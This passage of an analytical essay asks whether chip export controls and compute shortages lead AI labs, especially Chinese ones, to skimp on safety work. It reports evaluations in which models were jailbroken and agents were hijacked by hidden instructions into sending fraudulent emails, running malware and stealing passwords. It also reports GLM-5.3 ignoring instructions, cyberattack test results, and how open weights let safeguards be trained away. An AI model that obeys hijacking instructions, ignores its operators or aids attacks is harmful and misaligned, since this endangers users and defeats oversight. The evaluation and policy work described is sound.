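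The American record therefore justifies only small changes to the odds suggested by other industries. Those odds were about 55 per cent that premise 2 holds for compute-heavy safety work at a lab that has money but can't get chips. The Superalignment case might raise the figure to 60 or 65 for long-range safety research, and OpenAI's response to the break-in might lower it to about 50 for monitoring. For tests before release, deadlines have so far been a much better explanation than a shortage of chips.

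A better test may be starting. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in November 2026. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to 35 per cent, and Anthropic will reportedly not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Some AI start-ups may have rented more servers than they need, brokers told The Information for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

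If the shortage was holding safety work back, labs should now give that work a larger share of their compute. If priorities were the problem, the extra chips will go to customers and new models. Anthropic published the share of its compute that went to safety in one week of July 2026, when compute was still scarce. Repeating the measurement in 2027, over several weeks and with refused requests counted for both safety and capability teams, would give the first real before-and-after comparison. The comparison would still cover only one lab, and a big training run or another accident could make it harder to interpret.

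## Chinese labs under chip export controls

American and Chinese labs both run short of chips when demand grows faster than supply, but American law also bars Chinese labs from buying the best ones. If restrictions on compute make labs careless about safety, the effect should be easiest to see in China.

### How the controls have changed

The US Commerce Department began the controls in October 2022 and has changed direction several times since. The early rules covered chips above a certain performance, and Nvidia, the main supplier, twice designed weaker chips to sell just below the limit. These were the main steps:

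| Date | What the US government did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence to sell China the strongest AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly. | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Changed the limits to cover the A800 and H800. Nvidia designed the weaker H20. | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklisted about 140 more companies. | Tighter |
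| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20. | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply. | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 again, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. | Looser |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25 per cent cut. | Looser |
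| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. | Tighter |

Looser export controls have not always brought more chips to China, because the Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese ones. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from ordering the H20 soon after the US government had allowed its sale to China again.

Earlier export controls applied to physical chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that deals with renting, and it was in force by the 19th. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sellers also face extra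 licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This is an interim final rule, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), so the department can still revise it.

Diplomacy and scandal explain much of the rule's timing. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the rule came out as President Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. The government was also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under Justice Department investigation over Nvidia chips that may have ended up in China. Changes in how careful Chinese labs were did not prompt the tightening, so its date is useful to researchers studying the effects of a compute shortage.

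### How short of chips the labs are

Chinese labs say they are short of compute. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devotes huge amounts of compute to future models, while at Qwen "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". Lin put the chance that any Chinese company would leapfrog the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) reports that people at Tencent and Zhipu AI held similar views.

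Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concludes that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. The article draws on visits to several Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese industry.

Chinese labs are less short of money than of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the chip ban. Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, and its rival MiniMax together raised more than $1 billion when they listed their shares in January 2026. Chinese labs are therefore close to the case of a lab that can pay for staff but can't buy chips.

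The clearest estimate of how much the controls slow a lab is for Moonshot. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it usually releases a major model every six months, but would expect to take 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas compute (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

That forecast also implies how much of Moonshot's development compute is abroad. If research speed varies with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a lab that takes twice as long has a quarter of the compute, so about three quarters of Moonshot's is abroad. If speed is proportional to compute, the figure is half. On either assumption, four years of export controls had still left Moonshot able to use overseas chips for at least half of its development compute.

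So premise 3, that restrictions make labs short of compute, is true of Chinese labs, though less so before November 2026 than the wording of the rules suggests. The new rule may already be having an effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of The Business Times' sources said the new restrictions could delay it into 2027, although better American defences against copying had already held it up.

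The shortage is mostly relative. If the whole Chinese industry had as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, a lab with a twentieth of that would have about 87,000. That is not far below OpenAI's whole fleet two years earlier. Such a lab would have far fewer chips than its American rivals, but enough for any ordinary set of safety tests.

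### What the labs publish about safety

Most leading American labs publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Z.ai promised to publish one by February 2025 when it signed an international set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024, but it missed the deadline. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that included attacking their own models before release to find weaknesses.

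The most detailed Chinese safety framework came from outside the big commercial labs. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. It sets thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A company that wanted its own framework could have started from this one, and doing so would have required almost no chips.

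DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it publishes. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post quoted an unnamed source as saying that the company had tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because DeepSeek released no results and the source did not say which models the company had tested.

That same month, Nature published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, with much more about safety than the version DeepSeek had put online in January. The paper described how DeepSeek's own chat service uses a list of keywords to flag suspicious conversations, which another DeepSeek model then reviews. Running that model on only the flagged conversations saves compute, and Anthropic's newer classifiers use a similar approach. DeepSeek had enough chips for this screening and for the tests in the paper, and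 peer review seems to have given it a reason to report them.

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run or alter it. It planned to use that time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would get early access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

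This is weak evidence against premise 2. Z.ai was short of chips and in a race, but it still accepted a delay. However, that delay was only a few days longer than the 11 days Moonshot had planned between launching its Kimi K3 model in July and releasing the weights. The announcement was also good advertising, because it compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at hacking that only vetted organisations can use it.

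### What outside testers found

Most Chinese labs release open-weight models, so anyone with enough chips can download and test them instead of relying on what the labs publish about them. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of three DeepSeek models. It combined plainly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of these requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

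CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

The gaps are large, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. The commerce secretary presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want independent tests.

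Nine months later, a different Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and that it refused most malicious hacking questions, even with a jailbreak. But GLM-5.2 never refused to build working attacks on software when CAISI tested it as an agent with requests that weren't openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

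GLM-5.2's results can't be compared exactly with R1-0528's, because CAISI used different tests and the models come from different companies. Still, the improvement came while chips were scarce. Refusals and resistance to hijacking depend heavily on how a lab trains its model, and one Chinese lab clearly had enough compute to improve that training.

Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting the attack, and it finished in one of ten attempts.

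GLM-5.3 was stronger still. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests by Irregular, it repeatedly ignored instructions. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own models. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work evidently left many problems unfixed.

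Comparisons like these are somewhat unfair to Chinese labs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai uses in its own service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. The results therefore reflect Z.ai's decision to publish the weights as well as its safety efforts. Strict refusals are also not always helpful. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models had refused to help.

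### Would more chips have closed the gap?

Running the missing tests would have taken very little compute. Suppose a developer ran a model with 750 billion parameters, about the size of GLM-5.2, through the simulated company network ten times, using 100 million tokens each time. At two operations per parameter per token, this would take 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 4,200 hours on an H100 running at a tenth of its top speed. That would cost roughly $10,000 at March 2026 rental prices, and would occupy all the chips of a lab with 5,000 H100s for about 50 minutes. These estimates are too high, since large models like this one use only some of their parameters for each token.

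Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the public description of the model, gives its scores on three sets of hacking tests. One set has 869 tasks with time limits of up to six hours, and Z.ai ran Moonshot's and Alibaba's latest models on it as well as its own. The description doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 refuses malicious requests. A company that had the resources to test how well its competitors' models hack could also have measured its own model's refusals. Z.ai may have done so privately, but in that case it lacked a reason to publish the results.

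Testing would cost more in staff than in chips. Scott Alexander's estimate of $25 million for testing is almost a quarter of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million. But by July 2026 investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion, so it could have raised the money by selling less than 0.05% of the company. Lower Chinese salaries would also reduce the cost.

The Chinese labs' age explains little about their safety records. Z.ai started in 2019, two years before Anthropic. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, but so did xAI, which had far more compute and still got an F from the Future of Life Institute.

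Chinese labs might also worry less because their models are behind. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. A lab that releases abilities the world has already had for eight months may reasonably think it adds little danger. But the gap in hacking is narrowing. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from most of 2025. Being behind also can't explain the biology results, because models as strong as GLM-5.2 were already on sale in America with stronger safeguards. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and its overall abilities matched those of an OpenAI model from December 2025.

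Beliefs about risk are harder to measure, but Z.ai's behaviour suggests that they can change quickly. The company wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected", then became the first Chinese lab to give such a reason for a delay. Its access to American chips had not increased in the previous few months, but its model looked more dangerous, and foreign governments were perhaps watching more closely.

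DeepSeek may have run every test that an American lab runs and kept the results private. That could explain the missing reports, but not why its model answers 94 per cent of malicious requests. If DeepSeek did run the tests, it knew about the weakness and released the model anyway, which would point to its priorities as the cause even more clearly than if it had never tested for it.

Compute is most likely to explain the parts of a lab's safety work that outsiders can't see. Downloaded weights show how a lab trained its model, but not how much of its own service it monitors or how many of its internal agents' actions it checks. This monitoring and checking takes more chips than other safety work. If delivery already takes most of Qwen's compute, checking every conversation with a second model would add a heavy load. For monitoring, then, the evidence from Chinese labs doesn't change the roughly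 even odds that the American evidence gave premise 2.

Lin's remark also shows how safety's share of compute can fall without anyone singling out safety for cuts. Suppose customers take 70 per cent of compute at a Chinese lab, instead of the 45 in Gan's scenario, and the lab still gives capability research ten times as much as safety. Safety's share drops from 5 per cent to 2.7, but capability research's share falls by the same proportion. On these numbers, the lab cuts both kinds of research to serve its customers, rather than cutting safety to build stronger models faster.

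None of the developers quoted here blames a chip shortage for skipped safety work. Lin was talking about long-term research, and Moonshot about its release dates. In its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek blamed gaps in the model's general knowledge on having less training compute. Labs have an obvious reason not to admit skipping safety work, so their silence proves little. Still, the claim that the shortage caused the safety gap is an inference, because these developers haven't said so.

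### The tests that Chinese law requires

Chinese labs do carry out one kind of safety testing thoroughly. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of a chatbot or similar service and register it with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. A national standard lists 31 risks that the assessment must cover, including subversion, violent content, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy.

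The standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. On a separate set of questions, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Hundreds of services have registered, including those of labs that complain about a shortage of compute.

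The effect may be visible in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI tested the model on politically sensitive questions and found that its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. One explanation is that Moonshot trained the model carefully for the language its regulator checks. Another is that Chinese text already reflects censorship, so the model would have picked up some of the talking points without any deliberate effort by Moonshot.

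Registration supports the view that incentives matter, since labs do this work when they can't launch without it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scarce compute, because the tests use so little. If each of the 2,000 answers runs to 1,000 tokens, the whole question bank takes two million tokens, one five-hundredth of what ten runs through the simulated company network would take. Most of the work is done by the people who write the questions and judge the answers. The system shows that scarce chips don't prevent tests that need little compute, but not whether a lab would keep up compute-intensive monitoring if the law required it.

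The 31 risks also concern what a chatbot tells its users, which leaves out most of what worries people about advanced AI. Companies don't have to test whether a model can break into a network by itself or evade human control, so a Chinese lab can pass every required test and still know very little about these dangers. In the United States, a California law has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks since January 2026. Some of the difference between Chinese and American labs therefore comes from different legal requirements.

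### What a before-and-after test would look for

A better test would compare models released before and after the controls took effect. Open weights don't change after release, so researchers can give the same questions today to every open-weight model that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published. For each model, they would record how often it refuses dangerous requests, how easily attackers can hijack it, and how capable it is. Concordia AI has tested Chinese and Western models side by side since late 2025, so part of the testing setup already exists.

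If premise 2 is true, safeguards should get worse relative to capability when export controls tighten, and recover when they loosen. If safeguards and capability decline together, the shortage has hurt both equally. If safeguards keep improving, as they did between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2, the shortage has not outweighed whatever else was pushing the labs to improve.

Most past changes to the export controls make poor natural experiments. The US government reversed the April 2025 H20 ban after about three months, which is less time than a lab needs to develop a major model. Labs also stockpiled chips ahead of new rules, so a model may have been trained on chips bought a year or more before its release. China's registration system began two months before the US tightened its controls in October 2023, so their effects are hard to separate.

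November 2026 is a more promising test, because the rule should hurt some labs much more than others. Moonshot apparently depends heavily on rented chips abroad, while a lab that trains on chips it owns in China should lose little. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the rule takes effect, but they would have few labs to study. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. If three of the seven depend on foreign data centres, chance alone would give those three the three worst declines in safety one time in 35. It would put at least two of them among the worst three more than a third of the time.

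Researchers can't learn from old weights how labs monitored their services, so they would have to collect that evidence while the services are running. They could send the same harmful requests to each lab's own service every month and count how many it blocks. They could also ask labs what share of their agents' work they check, although few would answer. To get a baseline, researchers would need to start soon, while the labs still have models trained before the rule.

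Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, will be an early case to watch. It is late, and at about 3 trillion parameters it is four times the size of GLM-5.3. By the time the model is ready, Z.ai will have lost months to its competitors. Z.ai could again hold the weights back for safety checks, or publish them on launch day. A lab that is months late would be tempted to hurry whatever the cause of the delay, but people will blame the chip rule if Z.ai skips the checks.

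## What labs do instead when they cannot get chips

A lab that can't get enough chips can try to make up for it by rushing out a late model. It can also get more from the chips it has, train on a stronger model's answers, publish its weights so that others run the model on their own hardware, or find chips where American rules don't apply. Any of these can change how dangerous AI is, even if the lab cuts no safety work.

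### Getting more from each chip

A language model uses the earlier text to generate each new token. For every earlier token, it needs a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is now, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. The chip stores these lists of numbers in a KV cache because recomputing them for each new token would be slow. The cache grows with every token, and in long conversations the chip can spend more time fetching it than calculating.

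DeepSeek uses multi-head latent attention to store less data per token. A standard model computes separate keys and values in many parallel units, called heads, and stores them all. DeepSeek's model learns during training to compress them into one short list and stores only that list. In DeepSeek-V3, the list has 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, which takes about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. Storing the full keys and values for 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, would take 57 times as much memory.

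*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 328 kilobytes for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token document therefore takes up 7 gigabytes with DeepSeek's model, 33 with Alibaba's and 52 with Meta's. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a smaller cache lets a lab serve more customers on each chip. DeepSeek's newer V4 model has a still smaller cache, about 2 per cent the size of that of a common older design, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*.

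Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) credited the export controls with this kind of progress: "Scarcity fosters innovation." Engineers who can't get more of the best chips have to make good use of the ones they have. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently agrees. In an unconfirmed recording of a May 2026 investor meeting, translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says American labs don't learn to keep costs low because they don't have to.

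The history of latent attention supports this only partly. In 2019, three years before the export controls, Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed shrinking the same cache by having all the heads share one set of keys and values. Google researchers proposed a compromise in 2023, which the Alibaba and Meta models use. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that neither method performs as well as standard attention, so DeepSeek did improve on them. But Google, one of the world's richest labs, had already been working on the same problem.

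The export controls also hadn't reduced the memory on DeepSeek's chips, since the H800s it used to train V3 were mainly slower at exchanging data. A better example of a response to the controls is how DeepSeek splits its work into two batches, so that the chips can process one while transferring data for the other.

Epoch AI doubts that scarcity makes labs more inventive overall. New methods have to be tested at scale, which takes compute, and most of the compute labs buy goes to experiments. Scaling laws, reasoning models and the basic design of modern language models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI does see one advantage for labs with less compute. They can try riskier ideas because a failed small training run wastes less compute. Scarcity probably affects what labs work on more than how much they discover.

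Efficient methods also spread to other labs. DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) quotes Jerry Tworek, a research lead at OpenAI, saying that it greatly accelerated reinforcement learning research at most American labs. If the export controls pushed DeepSeek to find GRPO, they also sped up the labs they were meant to keep ahead. But efficient methods help safety work too. A monitor that reads an agent's long transcript needs a KV cache like any other model, so a smaller cache lets a lab monitor more on the same chips.

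### Rules that count compute

More efficient methods weaken rules that use compute to measure danger. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴. Epoch's very rough guess for OpenAI's o1, which R1 rivalled on some tests, is ten times that. Two models of similar ability can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

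A design called mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for training by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so it needs about a tenth as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 405B. Latent attention does little to reduce training computation, because it mainly saves memory when a model runs.

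Labs can also work around limits on individual chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent trained a leading open model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. The H20 is slower than the H100 but has more memory (96 gigabytes), and memory often limits the training of large models. Tencent's engineers made up for much of the lost speed with software that spreads the model across many chips.

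### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. A developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the best answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of compute because they can reuse the answer to one expensive question repeatedly.

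Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab reach similar broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If the saving is threefold, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips can train models as if it had three tenths. But distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed for safety experiments on full-size models, so for those the lab still has only a tenth. Capability can therefore outgrow safety research even if the lab divides its chips as before.

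In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens, partly through resellers that hide their customers' identities. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

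The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after mid-2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports 13 million exchanges between its Claude models and MiniMax, 3.4 million with Moonshot and 150,000 with DeepSeek, all through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.2 billion, less than the roughly 4 billion needed to distill R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic's figures therefore make heavy copying plausible for MiniMax and Moonshot, but less so for DeepSeek, unless it took much more from other American models.

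AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, adds that distillation's legal status is ambiguous and that American companies have used similar methods among themselves. These are fair points in defence of the technique, but they don't justify the use of fraudulent accounts.

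The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures don't measure distillation's contribution to China's AI sector.

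Labs distil only partly because chips are scarce. American labs distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In the unconfirmed recording, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling training data, and that time limits this work more than money or chips do. A rival model's answers can replace some of that data, so even a lab with plenty of chips would want them.

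### Whether the student inherits the safety training

Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards, but it reports no experiment supporting this, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. Experiments by others have had mixed results.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of one model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen then trained student models, which included smaller models from other developers and an older Qwen model, on the correct answers, none of which was about safety. The students then had to choose between finishing a task and avoiding a stated risk to people. The Qwen student avoided harm 59 per cent of the time when trained on the cautious version's answers, and 31 per cent when trained on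 the less cautious version's. The effect was weaker with a second pair of teacher models.

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's caution from ordinary answers. Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. But their two teachers refused such requests about equally often, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether students inherit a difference in refusals.

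*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals directly by distilling larger models into small, safety-trained models from the same families, using harmless instructions. The table shows how often the small models, or students, complied with harmful requests on the test where each worsened most. The last column covers students given the same instructions as plain text, without the usual chatbot formatting markers.

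| Student | Before distillation | After, with chat markers | After, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18% | 31% | 18% |

When Budathoki and colleagues trained the Gemma and Qwen students on the same data without a teacher, the students' refusals weakened about as much, so the teacher may not be the cause. Almost any further training, including distillation, can weaken refusals. The distilled students also learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, which a lab copying Claude through fake accounts normally can't see.

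Distillation has mixed effects on other properties. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models leaked less private information than ordinary chat models but produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that even distilling safety reasoning left a gap between the teacher and student models.

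A lab that distils therefore can't count on getting the teacher's safeguards and has to do its own safety training. That can work reasonably well. The US agencies accuse Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 known hijacking attacks in CAISI's tests. In Tang and Yen's experiment, later safety training made the reckless teacher's students more cautious, but they were still less cautious than students of the original, unmodified teacher.

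The US agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that copying is less useful. This defence could make matters worse, because a model trained on the altered answers might fail in ways its developer doesn't expect. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get the bad answers.

### Publishing the weights

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its servers. It published the model's weights before the end of the month. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that publishing weights lets a lab use computing capacity that other companies have paid for. Cloud companies can host the model, so it spreads much further than the lab's own chips would allow.

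Chan thinks limited compute makes this strategy more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. Moonshot had also published earlier Kimi models, so the overload can't have been its only reason. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) kept its flagship model closed in 2024, two years after the export controls began. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) quote its product director, Li Zixuan, as saying that DeepSeek's R1 changed this by showing that a company could become famous by publishing its model and still earn money from it. Li added that American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's paid service unless the company was open.

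Other companies' choices also suggest that chip scarcity is a secondary reason for releasing open weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its best models, although both face the same export controls. Meta had far more chips than any Chinese start-up when it published Llama in 2023. Anthropic ran short of chips in 2026 and rented more from SpaceX instead of publishing Claude. DeepSeek committed itself to open release while a hedge fund was funding it, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The Chinese government also favours open weights, partly because they let domestic chipmakers tune their hardware to the models.

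Releasing a model's weights is risky because people can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights. Classifiers and monitors run on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads the weights doesn't get them. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse some requests, but further training can remove those refusals. Budathoki and colleagues weakened the refusals of their small models by accident, using harmless data and four gaming graphics cards, and someone doing it deliberately could weaken them further.

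*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to build safety into the first stage of training instead of adding it at the end. A model trained this way kept more of its safety when others trained it further. This might make safeguards harder to remove, though a determined attacker with the weights can keep trying.

An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough compute to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. This is reassuring about someone running thousands of copies of a model, but less so about a single attacker. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete DeepSeek-V3 runs at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000. Kimi K3 is four times as large, but people who can't afford to buy the hardware can rent it.

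Open release also shifts the job of monitoring users away from the lab. If Moonshot lacks the chips to serve its customers, it probably lacks the chips to monitor them. A cloud company that hosts K3 can serve and monitor users, but it has no duty to use Moonshot's safeguards, and nobody monitors a copy on a private server. But published weights also make outside tests like CAISI's possible.

### Rented, smuggled and home-made chips

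Chinese labs' shortage of chips depends on how many they can get by other routes. Most Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad until the rules changed in November 2026. Some companies under American sanctions also rented chips. Gupta and colleagues cite reporting that iFlytek and SenseTime used a cloud company to access Nvidia's A100s.

Smuggling gets more attention than its scale may deserve. Estimates of smuggled chips were typically in the tens of thousands, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). A failure at the chipmaker TSMC, which made about 3 million chip dies for a company secretly acting for Huawei, mattered far more. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do a processor's computing, and RAND estimated that these had the combined computing power of about a million H100s, roughly what Meta had at the end of 2025.

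Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Cheung and Wang report that Liang told investors it takes four of them to match one from Nvidia, and that China can't yet make enough of them. Labs use them anyway. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* notes that Huawei's documentation describes support for running DeepSeek V4 from the day of its release. Baidu has also done part of a model's training on more than 5,000 of its own chips. Scarcity seems to have sped up the move to Chinese chips, but Huawei launched its Ascend line in 2018, before the export controls.

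Nobody has a firm total of China's AI compute. RAND's 2025 figures put China's share of the world's AI compute at 12 per cent and the United States' at 77 per cent, so China had about a sixth as much as America. Liang's figure for May 2026 was 5 per cent of America's compute. American construction and different ways of counting could each explain some of the difference.

These routes ease the shortage, which gives labs less reason to cut safety work but also lets them build dangerous models sooner. Who can oversee the chips depends on the route.

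| Source of chips | Who can see how a lab uses them | Who can cut the lab off |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | The data-centre operator, in part | The operator, or a government with power over it |
| Smuggled | Usually only the lab and its suppliers | Chinese authorities, if they find the chips |
| Chinese-made | The lab and the Chinese government | The Chinese government |

Rented chips are the easiest for outsiders to oversee. An operator knows roughly how much compute a customer uses, and a government could make access conditional on safety tests. The November rule on identifying end users improves this oversight. But if it also leads Chinese labs to stop renting chips, they will do more of their training where no foreign government can set conditions.

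A lab that uses smuggled chips has a reason to publish less about its work. Gupta and colleagues worked out what class of chip Tencent was using partly from training code Tencent had published. A lab with smuggled chips might withhold such code, along with details of its training runs that would help outside safety researchers.

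## Whether chip export controls make AI less safe overall

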